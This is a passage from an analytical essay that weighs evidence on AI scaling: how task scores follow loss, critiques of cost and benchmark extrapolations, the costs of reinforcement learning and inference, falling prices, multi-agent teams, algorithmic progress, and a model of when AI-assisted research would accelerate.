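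Schaeffer and his co-authors are convincing about tasks like addition, where the parts of an answer are easy to identify and mark. Their result is useful to a forecaster who can measure how often small models get each part right and knows how the parts combine. All-or-nothing marking is still reasonable, though, because someone who needs a correct sum can't use one with nine digits right out of ten, and a program with one bad line may not run.

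### How often task scores follow loss

The argument about metrics would matter less if loss reliably predicted task scores. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from a 2024 study by Samir Gadre and colleagues and found that scores improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell on only 18 of them, or 39 percent. On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, rose and then fell, fluctuated, showed no trend, or stayed flat before suddenly improving.

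Critics of scaling could easily read too much into the 39 percent figure. It is a share of one collection of tasks, and the unpredictable group includes tasks on which models improved a great deal after a slow start. Lourie, Hu and Cho also say their finding describes current practice, which better techniques might change. They show how much experimental details matter by comparing two studies that used the same test of common sense. Scores rose and fell in the first study but followed a clean trend in the second. The studies differed in model design and in how they presented the task, including the number of answer choices.

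The relation between loss and task performance also depends on the text used to measure the loss. Two sets of models, trained on different collections of web pages, followed the same curve on a test called HellaSwag when researchers measured the loss on ordinary web text, but one set appeared clearly better when they measured it on computer code.

Two follow-up studies from 2026 share some authors with the 2025 study. One of them, *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), tested the usual formula, an S-curve that converts loss into a score, on 66 tasks. It used each model's true later loss, so any error had to come from converting loss to a score. The formula's predictions were off by 3.56 percentage points on average. Its error was about four times as large on model families with different designs, sizes and training data as on new runs of familiar models.

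Hu and colleagues did better with a small neural network, whose forecasts missed by 1.99 points. The network used the language model's earlier scores and its predictions for individual tokens, because two models with the same average loss can be good at different things. However, it made its forecasts only after receiving scores from the first fifth of each training run, so the developer of a $10 billion run would have spent about $2 billion before getting a forecast.

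The other follow-up, *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026), is more hopeful. It found that small models are very sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings that researchers choose before training. With 4 trial settings per model size, the team could see no scaling law for loss, but with 256 they got an accurate one. Some of the irregularity in earlier work may therefore come from badly tuned small models. The paper also relies on an earlier finding that models trained on the same data have the same abilities whenever they have the same loss, even if their size and design differ.

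That finding helps a developer choose between two designs. It helps less in deciding whether to pay for a tenfold larger run, because the new model will reach a loss at which nobody has yet observed a model's abilities. Developers also change their training data from one generation of models to the next. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) points out that earlier attempts to predict scores had not covered graduate-level science or olympiad programming, which are closer to the abilities that superintelligence forecasts concern.

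### Coding scores against dollars

In *Scaling AI*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Lohn (2023) added training costs to OpenAI's coding chart. He assumed that GPT-4 cost $100 million to train and converted the chart's logarithms back into percentages. A $10 million model would solve a problem on about 64 percent of attempts and a $100 million model on 74 percent. Extending the curve gave about 80 percent at $1 billion and just over 91 percent at $1 trillion. (CSET's summary rounds these to 65, 75, 80 and 90.) Lohn concluded that the returns diminish sharply.

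The middle column below gives his figures, plus a value for $10 billion interpolated between his last two using a power law. The right-hand column gives the same models' results on a harder test, in which they must solve ten such problems in a row, each on the first attempt.

| Training cost | One problem | Ten problems in a row |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 64% | 1% |
| $100 million | 74% | 5% |
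| $1 billion | 80% | 11% |
| $10 billion | 85% | 19% |
| $1 trillion | 91% | 39% |

The gain from each tenfold increase in spending shrinks on single problems, from 10 points to 6, then 5, then about 3, but it grows on ten problems in a row, from 4 points to 6, then 8, then about 10. A developer deciding whether to go from $1 billion to $10 billion would see the same model gain 5 points on the first test and 8 on the second.

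The flattening in Lohn's chart therefore comes from the percentage scale. It can't be evidence that models stop improving, because in the formula behind the chart they improve by a constant proportion forever. Between his first two figures, the negative logarithm of the pass rate falls by a third, about as much as reducible loss falls with a tenfold increase. With only two rounded numbers, this may be a coincidence, but it is what we would expect from the ten-token calculation.

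But his point about cost holds, because a model that cost $1 trillion would still usually fail to solve ten fairly easy problems in a row.

The exact figures are unreliable. They are based on 23 problems from the third-easiest group, and the last one is extrapolated a factor of 10,000 beyond any model in the data. Cost estimates near the top of the scale are especially sensitive to the curve used. Lohn estimated that reaching 94.4 percent by scaling alone would cost over a quadrillion dollars, but a simple power law through his own figures for 64 and 74 percent gives about $1.6 trillion. The 5-point gain is also not much larger than the average error of 3.56 points that Hu and colleagues found in predicting scores on their tasks, even with the loss known exactly.

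Lohn chose 94.4 percent because it was the record when he wrote. A system that adapted GPT-4 for programming had set it, whereas GPT-4 alone scored 67 percent on the full test. Adapting an existing model had already produced a higher score than he projected for a ten-thousandfold increase in spending.

### The MMLU-Pro "wall"

Shukla (2025), in *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns*, drew a similar curve for MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. He fitted an S-curve to the scores of two models, Llama 3 70B at about 10²⁴ FLOP and Claude 4.1 at about 10²⁵. The curve reaches 90 percent, which he treats as a stand-in for AGI, at 10²⁵ FLOP and levels off near 95 percent. He concluded that each further tenfold increase in compute would add only one or two percentage points and scale alone will not lead to AGI.

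This is much weaker evidence than OpenAI's forecast. Shukla chose a type of curve that has a ceiling, so his fit would have shown one whatever the data. He found that several other curves agreed at high compute, but the ones he names also level off. Two models are also too few to check where the ceiling lies. They come from different developers, and *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that training after the main run can shift scores substantially with no change in pretraining compute. Such training may explain much of the difference between Llama and Claude.

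Shukla also uses the wrong exponent for compute. He takes 0.34 from Hoffmann and colleagues, but in their formula that is the exponent for the number of parameters. The exponent for compute is about 0.15. With an exponent of 0.34, a tenfold increase in compute would remove over half of the reducible loss instead of about a third, so his curve probably rises and levels off too quickly.

His numbers are also slightly inconsistent. Besides the one or two points, he gives gains of about 12 points per tenfold increase in compute at 10²⁵ FLOP, 3 at 10²⁶ and less than 1 beyond 10²⁷. Starting from 90 percent, these gains lead to a ceiling of about 99 percent, not 95.

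The slopes still give a rough answer for the running example. At the prices Lohn used in 2023, $1 billion bought between 1.4 and 4.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Raising spending to $10 billion adds about 1 to 1.5 points on Shukla's curve, in line with his headline figure. But the same slopes imply that the gap between the score and its ceiling shrinks by 72 percent with each tenfold increase. The models on this curve are therefore making far fewer avoidable mistakes at each step, and their scores rise little only because they are already close to the ceiling.

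### Ceilings in tests and in models

Some tests have a maximum achievable score below 100 percent. If 5 percent of the official answers were wrong, a model that knew every right answer would score about 95. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) adds a constant to OpenAI's formula for pass rates to represent error that no amount of compute removes. A constant of 0.05 would put the ceiling at 95 percent. A forecaster needs to know whether this error comes from the test or the model, but can't tell from the constant.

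Researchers can check whether a test caused scores to flatten by giving the same models a harder test of the same skill. If scores on the harder test keep rising with each tenfold increase in compute, the easier test caused the flattening. If they also level off well below full marks, the model or its training is the more likely cause. Researchers have to change tests frequently anyway because, according to Sarma and colleagues, leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release.

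A critic who stays with an old benchmark will keep seeing progress stall, but switching to new benchmarks creates the opposite bias. Designers usually make a new benchmark hard enough that current models fail it, so the models start near the bottom of the S-curve, with the steep part ahead. A forecaster who always follows the newest benchmark will therefore keep seeing rapid progress.

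## The cost of reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

Until 2024, developers trying to improve their models spent most of their money on pretraining, the text-prediction stage that the scaling laws describe. That year OpenAI released o1, which generates thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers. Reasoning models like o1 add two expenses. The first is a stage of reinforcement learning (RL) after pretraining, in which the model attempts tasks, a program checks the results, and training makes the model more likely to repeat whatever led to success. The second is running the finished model, which uses far more inference compute because it generates reasoning tokens as well as the answer.

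At first, RL used little compute compared with pretraining. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early Chinese reasoning model, used 100,000 GPU-hours for RL, or 3.75 percent of its pretraining compute (a GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour). It also reports that RL compute grew more than tenfold from o1 to its successor o3, and by a similar factor from xAI's Grok 3 to Grok 4.

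A developer with ten times the money can spend it on more reinforcement learning, longer reasoning, or more copies of the model running in parallel. The gains from these need not follow the formulas for pretraining.

### Ord's reading of the o1 chart

OpenAI announced o1 with two charts of its accuracy on AIME, a mathematics contest for strong American high-school students. One plotted accuracy against RL compute and the other against inference compute. The horizontal axes have no numbers, but they are logarithmic and each covers about a hundredfold range. Ord compares the slopes in *The Scaling Series*, a set of essays on the costs of AI. Accuracy rose from roughly 20 to 80 percent with 100 times the inference compute, but only from about 33 to 66 percent with 100 times the RL compute. The RL line has half the slope, so going from 20 to 80 percent through RL would take twice as many tenfold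 increases, or 10,000 times the compute.

These gains are easier to compare as odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A score of 20 percent means odds of 1 to 4, and 80 percent means odds of 4 to 1. A 100-fold increase in inference compute therefore multiplied the odds by 16, or by 4 for each tenfold increase. A 100-fold increase in RL compute multiplied them by about 4, or by about 2 for each tenfold increase. If both lines are the middle stretches of S-curves that level off at 100 percent, each tenfold increase multiplies the odds by the same factor anywhere on the curve.

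| Score before | After ten times the RL | After ten times the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 33% | 50% |
| 50% | 67% | 80% |
| 80% | 89% | 94% |

A chart from OpenAI's launch of o3 allows a rough check of the rule. Over about four tenfold increases in RL compute, the score on another version of AIME rose from about 26 to 88 percent. The odds of a correct answer grew 21-fold, compared with the 16-fold growth the rule predicts.

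Ord then estimates how much RL compute would match a jump between GPT generations, which took about 100 times the pretraining compute. He uses two earlier estimates that 100 times the training compute is worth about 1,000 times the inference compute. Since RL needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference for the same gain, he arrives at a million times the RL compute. This figure is fragile because it multiplies one rough exponent by another. If the RL slope were two-thirds of the inference slope instead of half, the estimate would fall to about 32,000 times, and if the slopes were equal, it would fall to 1,000 times.

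Ord argues that RL would scale badly because it gives a model much less feedback than pretraining does. A model gets a correction at every token in pretraining, but in RL it may write thousands of tokens and learn only whether the final answer was right. He estimates that this cuts the information available per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

The first developers to use RL could nevertheless scale it up cheaply. When RL adds 1 percent to the cost of pretraining, a tenfold increase in RL raises the total training cost by only 9 percent. The same increase is much more expensive once the two stages cost the same, which a chart from xAI suggested was already true of Grok 4 in July 2025. In the running example, a developer that splits its $1 billion training budget equally between pretraining and RL would need $5.5 billion to increase RL alone tenfold. Ord concluded in October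 2025 that one more cheap jump might be possible, after which AI would progress more slowly than people expected from the growth in compute.

### Paying once or paying at every use

Ord also argues that most of the benefit of RL comes from making longer reasoning useful. In one early comparison, RL improved a model's answers somewhat at a fixed length, but the answers improved much more because RL also let the model make good use of about 30 times as many tokens. A developer can spread the one-off cost of training over all its customers, but longer reasoning adds to the cost of every use.

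This difference can make RL the better buy even though it scales half as well. On Ord's figures, using ten times as much RL improves performance about as much as using three times as much reasoning. The developer in the example would pay a one-time extra $4.5 billion for the RL, while longer reasoning would add about 2.2 times its existing inference bill. RL is therefore cheaper if the inference bill without longer reasoning would exceed about $2.1 billion over the model's lifetime. This comparison slightly overstates the case for RL, because customers can save long reasoning for hard questions and RL tends to make models write more.

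The costs matter especially for agents, models that use tools and carry out tasks with little supervision. METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, has grown exponentially since GPT-2. Ord notes that over the same seven years, models grew about 4,000-fold in parameters and came to use about 100,000 times as many tokens per task. Efficiency gains offset some of the added cost. But if the cost of a task has grown faster than its length, higher spending explains part of METR's trend, and the best agents are becoming less competitive with people on cost.

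Ord's estimates for individual models show how steeply costs can rise near a model's limit. He puts GPT-5 at about $13 per hour of human work on 45-minute tasks and $120 per hour on two-hour tasks. The longer task therefore costs roughly $240 and the shorter one $10, a difference of about 25 times for a task less than three times as long. He puts o3 at $350 an hour on tasks at its full horizon of an hour and a half, which is more than a human would charge, and o3 fails half of those tasks.

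Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, disputes that automation is becoming unaffordable. It calculates that leading models complete tasks at their 50 percent horizon for roughly 3 percent of what a human would cost, and that this share has not risen as the models have improved. In *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, it argues that rising costs make an agent less competitive when it needs more compute for the same task, but not when it is doing a bigger task, for which a human would also charge more.

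That distinction is right, and it weakens any argument based on total tokens per task. The 3 percent should be adjusted upward, because a customer whose agent fails half the time pays for an average of two attempts per success, plus the work of checking them. Even 6 percent leaves a wide margin. Ord's examples are 2025 models at the point where extra spending had almost stopped helping, so they are weak evidence about the cost of an ordinary task and better evidence about what happens when someone tries to push a given model well beyond the range where it works well.

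### Controlled experiments on RL

Ord had to work from charts with missing numbers because developers rarely publish their training curves. Khatri and colleagues, most of whom worked at Meta or did the research there, ran their own experiments, using more than 400,000 GPU-hours in total. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 53,000 mathematics problems and held back 1,000 others. Every 100 training steps, the model tried each of these 16 times. The average pass rate followed an S-curve:

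R − R₀ = (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)ᴮ)

R is the pass rate after C units of RL compute, R₀ is the starting pass rate, and A is the ceiling. M is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the ratio of gain made to gain remaining by 10ᴮ. The rule from Ord's chart, in which the odds double with each tenfold increase, is the case where R₀ is zero, A is 100 percent and B is about 0.3. A model that has made half of its possible gain would reach 67 percent of it after a tenfold increase if B is 0.3, and 91 percent if B is 1.

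The ceiling makes this formula more pessimistic than the pretraining laws. The fitted ceiling for the team's best recipe, ScaleRL, was 61 percent, so under this formula no amount of RL spending would get the model to 62. Anyone who takes the gain per tenfold increase in spending from the middle of such a curve and assumes it will continue will predict too much improvement.

But the same model could have a different ceiling if the RL setup changed. Khatri and colleagues raised the ceiling from 52 to 61 percent by using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer, which removed small mismatches between the software that generated answers and the software that trained the model on them. Changing the type of loss function or the number of answers per training step also moved the ceiling. Other choices, such as the order of the problems, mainly changed how fast the model approached it. Some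 methods that led at small scale fell behind at large scale.

A larger model also helped a great deal. A later revision of the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) notes that Meta's larger Scout model overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the RL compute. Longer reasoning during training also raised the performance ceiling, but it slowed early progress. The developer in the running example might therefore do better to split its money between pretraining and RL than to spend it all on one.

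These fits rest on many measurements from each run, unlike Shukla's curve through two models, and the team tested them by training for longer. They fitted one curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and correctly predicted the pass rate at 100,000. For Scout, they fitted the first 16,000 GPU-hours and predicted the pass rate at 45,000. These forecasts extend compute by factors of two and nearly three, whereas OpenAI predicted GPT-4's coding scores across a factor of a thousand. Nobody has shown publicly that an RL curve stays accurate across even a tenfold increase in compute. The experiments also added compute by reusing the same problems, and a developer that buys new and more varied problems may find a different ceiling.

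The results give some support to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), which accepts much of Ord's argument but doubts his figure of 10,000, citing the missing axis numbers and the small number of data points. It also notes that ScaleRL's curve is more than twice as steep as the curve for GRPO, a widely used RL method. Doubling the slope of the o1 line would cut Ord's 10,000 to 100, the same as for inference. OpenAI also had little reason to make RL efficient while it was a tiny part of the bill. Epoch AI concedes that the ScaleRL experiments used far less compute than o1 or o3, and outsiders don't know whether OpenAI's method had the same room for improvement. Ord's figure is best treated as an estimate from two models released in 2024 and 2025, and it is too uncertain to support his conclusion that RL has nearly reached its limit.

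### What the same ability costs a year later

Epoch AI also objects that inference costs don't stay high. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27 percent in April 2025. GPT-5.2, set to reason briefly, reached the same score in December with about 5 million. Each of its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold, but that is equivalent to fivefold a year. Epoch AI estimates that costs generally fall very roughly five- to tenfold a year. At tenfold a year, a task that costs $50,000 when an AI first completes it would cost $500 two years later.

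The price falls because developers train small models to imitate the reasoning of large ones, models learn to reach answers in fewer tokens, and chips improve. Epoch AI adds that these small models tend to be brittle and do unusually well on benchmarks, so the measured fall in price may overstate the real one.

The measurements differ widely. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) combined price records from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, with data from Epoch AI. They found that the cost of reaching a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering fell five- to tenfold each year. To isolate the effect of better methods, they looked only at open models, which anyone can run and where competition should already have eliminated profits, and removed the effect of cheaper hardware. That left a fall of about threefold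 a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) puts the hardware effect at about 1.3-fold and gives an interval of 1.5 to 6.8 times a year for the effect of methods on one science test.

Multiplying the two gives about fourfold, so perhaps a factor of 1.3 to 2.6 a year came from competition and other economic pressures. The estimate is rough because the figures cover different sets of models. Forecasters should not project the economic part very far, since sellers can't keep cutting their profit margins once those margins are gone.

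*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) reports a much slower fall. Zhu collected 21,024 list prices for 3,208 models and placed models on a single capability scale fitted to 4,605 benchmark scores. He used regression to estimate how the price per token changed with capability held constant. From January 2025 to July 2026, that price fell by about 40 percent a year, with a 95 percent interval of 10 to 59 percent. The average price of the models on sale rose slightly, and the whole decline came from new models offering more capability for a similar price. The decline happened in a few steps during 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the market. Zhu found no decline in the first seven months of 2026.

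At the other extreme, Epoch AI announced in September 2026 that the price of AI was falling 13-fold a year. According to Zhu, this figure comes from estimating the cost of completing tasks since 2023 across different models, reasoning settings and token budgets.

| Source | What the price buys | Fall per year | Time until ten times cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | a completed task | 13-fold | 11 months |
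| Gundlach and colleagues | a fixed benchmark score | 5- to 10-fold | 12 to 17 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues, better methods only | a fixed benchmark score | about 3-fold | 25 months |
| Zhu | a token at fixed capability | 1.7-fold | 4.5 years |

Some of the gap arises because the studies measure different prices. The price per token doesn't reflect savings from using fewer tokens. In the FrontierMath example, the price per token nearly tripled while the cost of the result fell to a third. The other studies also track the cheapest model that reaches a given standard, whereas Zhu averages over all models on sale. This second difference explains only a limited part of the gap, because even the cheapest capable models in his data became only 1.6 to 2.3 times cheaper per token each year.

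The cost of the whole task is the right measure for someone who wants a job done, and Zhu could not establish that it fell. He acknowledges that the test was weak. He had only one set of token counts, from the summer of 2026, and had to assume that they also held in earlier months. His data also covered only 14 of the 87 models that Epoch AI's cost frontier depends on. His null result is therefore not evidence against the 13-fold figure, but the flat prices of 2026 are a reason not to assume that the earlier rate will continue.

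Falling prices are a reply to part of Ord's argument. If costs fall five- to tenfold a year, customers will be able to buy ten times as much reasoning for the same money in 12 to 17 months. But Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of running the leading models rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the models were bigger and reasoned for longer. Older abilities were getting cheaper while the newest were getting more expensive, and a forecast of superintelligence concerns the newest. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* predicts that a compute shortage will widen this price gap by making the best models more expensive while everyday users move to smaller ones.

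### Many agents at once

A developer can also spend inference compute on running many agents in parallel. The simplest way is to give them all the same problem separately and keep the best result. If each attempt has a 5 percent chance of success and the attempts are independent, ten agents have a 40 percent chance of at least one success, and a hundred have a 99 percent chance. If the model solves a problem only once in a thousand attempts, ten agents have just a 1 percent chance. The developer also needs a way to tell which result is best.

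Agents can instead exchange messages and divide up the work. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that 10,000 agents had solved a famous mathematical problem about fluid flow in a few days. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next "scaling law"* reports that Noam Brown, who works on such systems at OpenAI, said he had no evidence that so many were necessary. Perhaps 1,000 would have done nearly as well, but testing this was too expensive. He attributed less than a tenth of the success to teamwork and most of the rest to the underlying model. If he is right, models were still becoming much more capable nearly a year after Ord's warning about RL, though Brown did not say which kind of training was responsible.

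Naam argues that parallel agents are one more input with diminishing returns, and that the returns diminish unusually fast. He compares curves from experiments with up to 100 agents to the curves that modellers assume when they predict an intelligence explosion. When both are extended to a billion agents, the assumed gains are orders of magnitude larger than the experimental ones. His charts set each curve's gain from one to ten agents equal to one unit, so they compare how quickly the gains shrink, not how large they are. Extending the experimental curves from 100 agents to a billion also means extrapolating across seven tenfold increases. Naam admits that he has less experimental data than he would like and says that better ways of dividing up problems could change the results.

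The largest published test of fixed teams supports him. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave teams of one to a hundred copies of Claude Opus 5.5 tasks lasting up to 24 hours. Scores rose with team size, but with diminishing returns, and the biggest improvement came between one agent and ten. After two hours, 100 agents were far ahead of 10 or 30, but the smaller teams caught up when they had more time, so the extra agents mostly made the work faster.

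Economists describe this with an exponent, λ (lambda), where N workers together do as much as N^λ workers who don't get in each other's way. Understanding AI reports Ord's estimate that λ is between 0.5 and 0.7 for teams of GPT-5.6 Sol, about the same as for human teams. Ten times as many agents would then finish a job three to five times as fast, at two to three times the cost. A developer racing a competitor might gladly pay that. The exponent matters only for jobs that some number of agents can do.

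Researchers still dispute whether teams of agents can solve problems that a single agent can't solve even with enough time. Researchers at Microsoft and Berkeley found that teams beat individual agents on certain benchmarks even when the individuals had ample time, and that the team finished one task that no individual did. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, from Google Research, compared 180 arrangements of agents. Teams with a central coordinator did 81 percent better than a single agent on work that splits easily, such as financial analysis. On reasoning in which each step depends on the last, every kind of team did 39 to 70 percent worse.

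Some apparent benefits of teamwork come from giving the team more compute. *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) tested 134 simulated household tasks and found that a team with two to three times the compute only tied with one agent; both scored 74 percent. In a comparison that *PACE* (2026) re-analyses, teams answered questions better than single agents when both had just 100 tokens for thinking, too few for either to finish. From 500 tokens upwards, the single agents were slightly ahead. Results on programming are more favourable to teams. Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, found that teams beat solo agents on long software projects but cost three to seven times as much. Mixing models reduced the cost. One mixed team of 17 came within 1.4 points of a strong team of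 five and cost 70 percent less.

Putting every agent in one team may also be a mistake. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) ran several teams separately and kept the best result, which beat both a single large team and the same number of agents working alone. The advantage grew with the budget, so Naam's curves for single teams may understate what a tenfold increase in agents could achieve. The evidence is thin, with only 10 or 11 team runs per task, and the method needs a reliable way to pick the best result. A program can check a formal proof or test software, but it can't easily judge which of ten research plans is best.

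## Gains from better methods rather than more spending

Developers improve their methods every year while they raise their budgets. On a chart of capability against spending, the more expensive models are also newer, so their developers had better methods. A forecaster who treats the slope as the return on spending therefore attributes to spending some gains that came from better methods.

Ord's essay for Forethought cites Epoch AI figures that show how large this error can be. Training compute for leading models grew about fourfold a year, while better methods cut the compute needed for a given result about threefold a year. At these rates, compute takes 20 months to grow tenfold, and methods improve about sixfold in that time. Each tenfold step along the spending axis therefore raises effective compute 62-fold, which is equivalent to 1.8 tenfold steps. If scores on the chart rise by ten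 points per step, compute alone accounts for only 5.6 of those points. A developer that raised its spending from $1 billion to $10 billion overnight, with the same methods, would get a little over half the gain it expected.

### Estimates of algorithmic progress

Researchers call improvements in methods "algorithmic progress". Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, define algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If a new method needs a third of the compute, efficiency triples. As a simple illustration, they cite the training needed to match GPT-2's loss, which fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year.

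*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimates that better methods reduced the compute needed to reach a given loss by a factor of three each year, or about 20,000 over nine years. The estimate comes from a formula for loss fitted to 230 past models, 103 of them transformers.

The historical approach can also confuse gains from better methods with gains from spending, because the developers with the most compute may also have the best methods. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an argument by Parker Whitfill that correcting for this could shrink the total by about a factor of ten. But spread over nine years, a tenfold error lowers the annual rate only from 3 to about 2.3.

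Other estimates cover more than text prediction. Cunningham and colleagues list two for the whole process of building a model, including training after pretraining. Whitfill's group estimated 3.5-fold a year in 2025, and Ho estimated tenfold in 2026. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated about sixfold, with a range from 1 to 50. In the same month, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, estimated that "catch-up" progress, which means matching what an earlier model could already do, was 16- to 60-fold a year.

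The last column of the table gives the time that better methods would take to match a tenfold increase in spending.

| Estimate | Gain per year | Time to match one tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, small models | 1.5-fold | 5.7 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues, largest models | 2.5-fold | 2.5 years |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3-fold | 2.1 years |
| Whitfill's group, 2025 | 3.5-fold | 1.8 years |
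| Epoch AI, December 2025 | 6-fold | 1.3 years |
| Ho, 2026 | 10-fold | 1 year |
| MIRI researcher, catch-up only | 16- to 60-fold | 7 to 10 months |

Catch-up is faster partly because a follower can learn from the leader. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* explains that small companies can in effect multiply their compute severalfold by training on the outputs of larger models. Their savings depend on compute that someone else paid for, so the best models won't necessarily improve at the catch-up rate.

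Even without the catch-up figure, the estimates differ widely. Epoch AI's range runs from no gain from better methods to a gain equivalent to increasing spending tenfold every seven months. Better data would narrow the range, but developers have mostly stopped disclosing how much compute they use, and Cunningham and colleagues point out that outside estimates for models since 2024 are uncertain.

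Taken literally, the table implies that the developer in the running example could keep its training budget at $1 billion instead of spending $10 billion, and wait 2.1 years at Ho's 2024 rate or 1.3 years at Epoch AI's. But the discoveries also cost money. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs took only 10 percent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 and experiments took the rest. At that ratio, each $1 billion training run comes with $9 billion of experiments.

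### Savings that appear only at scale

Some writers conclude that spending matters less than it did because it now costs less to reach abilities that earlier models already had. Sara Hooker argues in *On the Slow Death of Scaling* that the relation between training compute and performance has become uncertain and is changing quickly. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI appears to have trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. This is good evidence against ranking models by the size of their training runs, but weaker evidence that money has stopped mattering, since spending more on experiments may reduce the size of the final run a developer needs.

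Gundlach and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They took a small modern transformer, replaced its components one at a time with older versions, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most changes had reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, including the switch from the older LSTM design to transformers, they had reduced it 7.9-fold, whereas multiplying the separate savings would have predicted 21.7-fold. Even with a generous allowance for techniques they had not tested, they could explain a saving of less than 100-fold on small models, compared with the historical estimate of 22,000-fold for 2012 to 2023.

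Gundlach and colleagues then trained transformers and LSTMs of several sizes. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach one level of loss and 29 times less to reach a lower one, so its advantage grew with scale. The 2022 correction to the balance between model size and data also helps more in large runs. When they extended their curves to 2023 levels of compute, they could account for a 3,360-fold saving in compute. The transformer and the 2022 correction made up 88 percent of that saving on a logarithmic scale. Ho and colleagues had credited the transformer with only about a fifth of the total.

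If savings depend on scale, the measured rate of progress depends on the model researchers use as a baseline. Suppose nobody had invented anything after the transformer and developers had only bought more compute each year. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM would have kept growing, so a researcher using the LSTM as the baseline would have recorded steady algorithmic progress, while one using the first transformer would have recorded none.

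The experiments are small for such a large conclusion. The biggest transformer had 29 million parameters, less than a two-thousandth of Chinchilla's size, and the 88 percent figure comes from extending the curves far beyond that. Gundlach and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody knows what balance between model size and data many developers used. But they did measure the transformer's growing advantage over the LSTM, which is enough to undermine the common forecasting assumption that methods and compute contribute separate factors that can be multiplied together. A developer that waits two years and still spends $1 billion may find that some of the new methods would have helped only in the $10 billion run.

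### Constants that keep falling

Ord argues that better methods lower only a constant in the cost of scaling. He compares this to computer science, where nobody calls lowering the constant of an exponential-time algorithm great progress.

The experiments by Gundlach and colleagues partly support him. Transformers without the improvements made since 2017 had nearly the same scaling exponent as modern ones, so those improvements only lowered a constant. The choice between two common training procedures also had little effect on the exponent. But the move from LSTMs to transformers, the largest single improvement in the study, did change it. Researchers have therefore improved the exponent at least once, though perhaps not since then.

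Ord's comparison with computer science also fails when the constant factor falls every year. Suppose that each equal step in ability takes ten times the compute of the last. A single threefold saving is worth about half a step, and each further step still takes ten times as much compute. A threefold saving every year allows a whole step every 2.1 years on a flat budget, for as long as the savings continue. Savings that compound in this way can offset exponentially rising compute requirements without any change in the exponent.

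Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, turns this into a requirement. Developers pay for electricity, machines and time, and how much calculation those buy depends on chips, number formats, software and model design. Lu supposes that a developer uses the same resources every year and that efficiency doubles β times a year. After *t* years, the share of the reducible loss that remains is

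(1 + (2^(βt) − 1) / (β ln 2))^(−κ)

where κ is the exponent for compute. With the 0.154 that follows from the 2022 scaling law, ten years without any doublings would leave 69 percent of the reducible loss. A doubling every two years, roughly the pace of Moore's law, would leave 50 percent. A doubling every 16 months, which researchers measured for image recognition between 2012 and 2019, would leave 41 percent. All three figures are optimistic, because the formula adds up the calculation from every year as if a single model could use it all.

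Lu is right about a developer with a flat budget, which would need efficiency to double about every seven months to get ten times the effective compute every two years. But "required" is too strong while budgets are still growing. On Ord's figures, more compute supplied about 60 percent of the growth in effective compute and better methods about 40 percent, so a developer with enough money can manage with fewer doublings. And showing that scaling needs these doublings gives no reason to expect that researchers will keep finding them.

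### When AI speeds up AI research

If AI takes over some of that research, the curve could bend upward. Aschenbrenner's step from AGI to superintelligence relies on this feedback loop. Cunningham and colleagues set out when it would speed up without any growth in staff or compute. Let *A* be algorithmic efficiency, and suppose that researchers add to it at a speed proportional to A^E. Progress accelerates by itself if

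E = d + m × n > 1

The first term, *d*, measures how past discoveries affect the search for new ones. It is the percentage by which discovery speeds up when efficiency rises by 1 percent, and it is below 1 if each further percentage gain is harder to find than the last. The product *m × n* measures AI's contribution. A 1 percent rise in efficiency raises capability by *m* percent, and a 1 percent rise in capability speeds up research by *n* percent.

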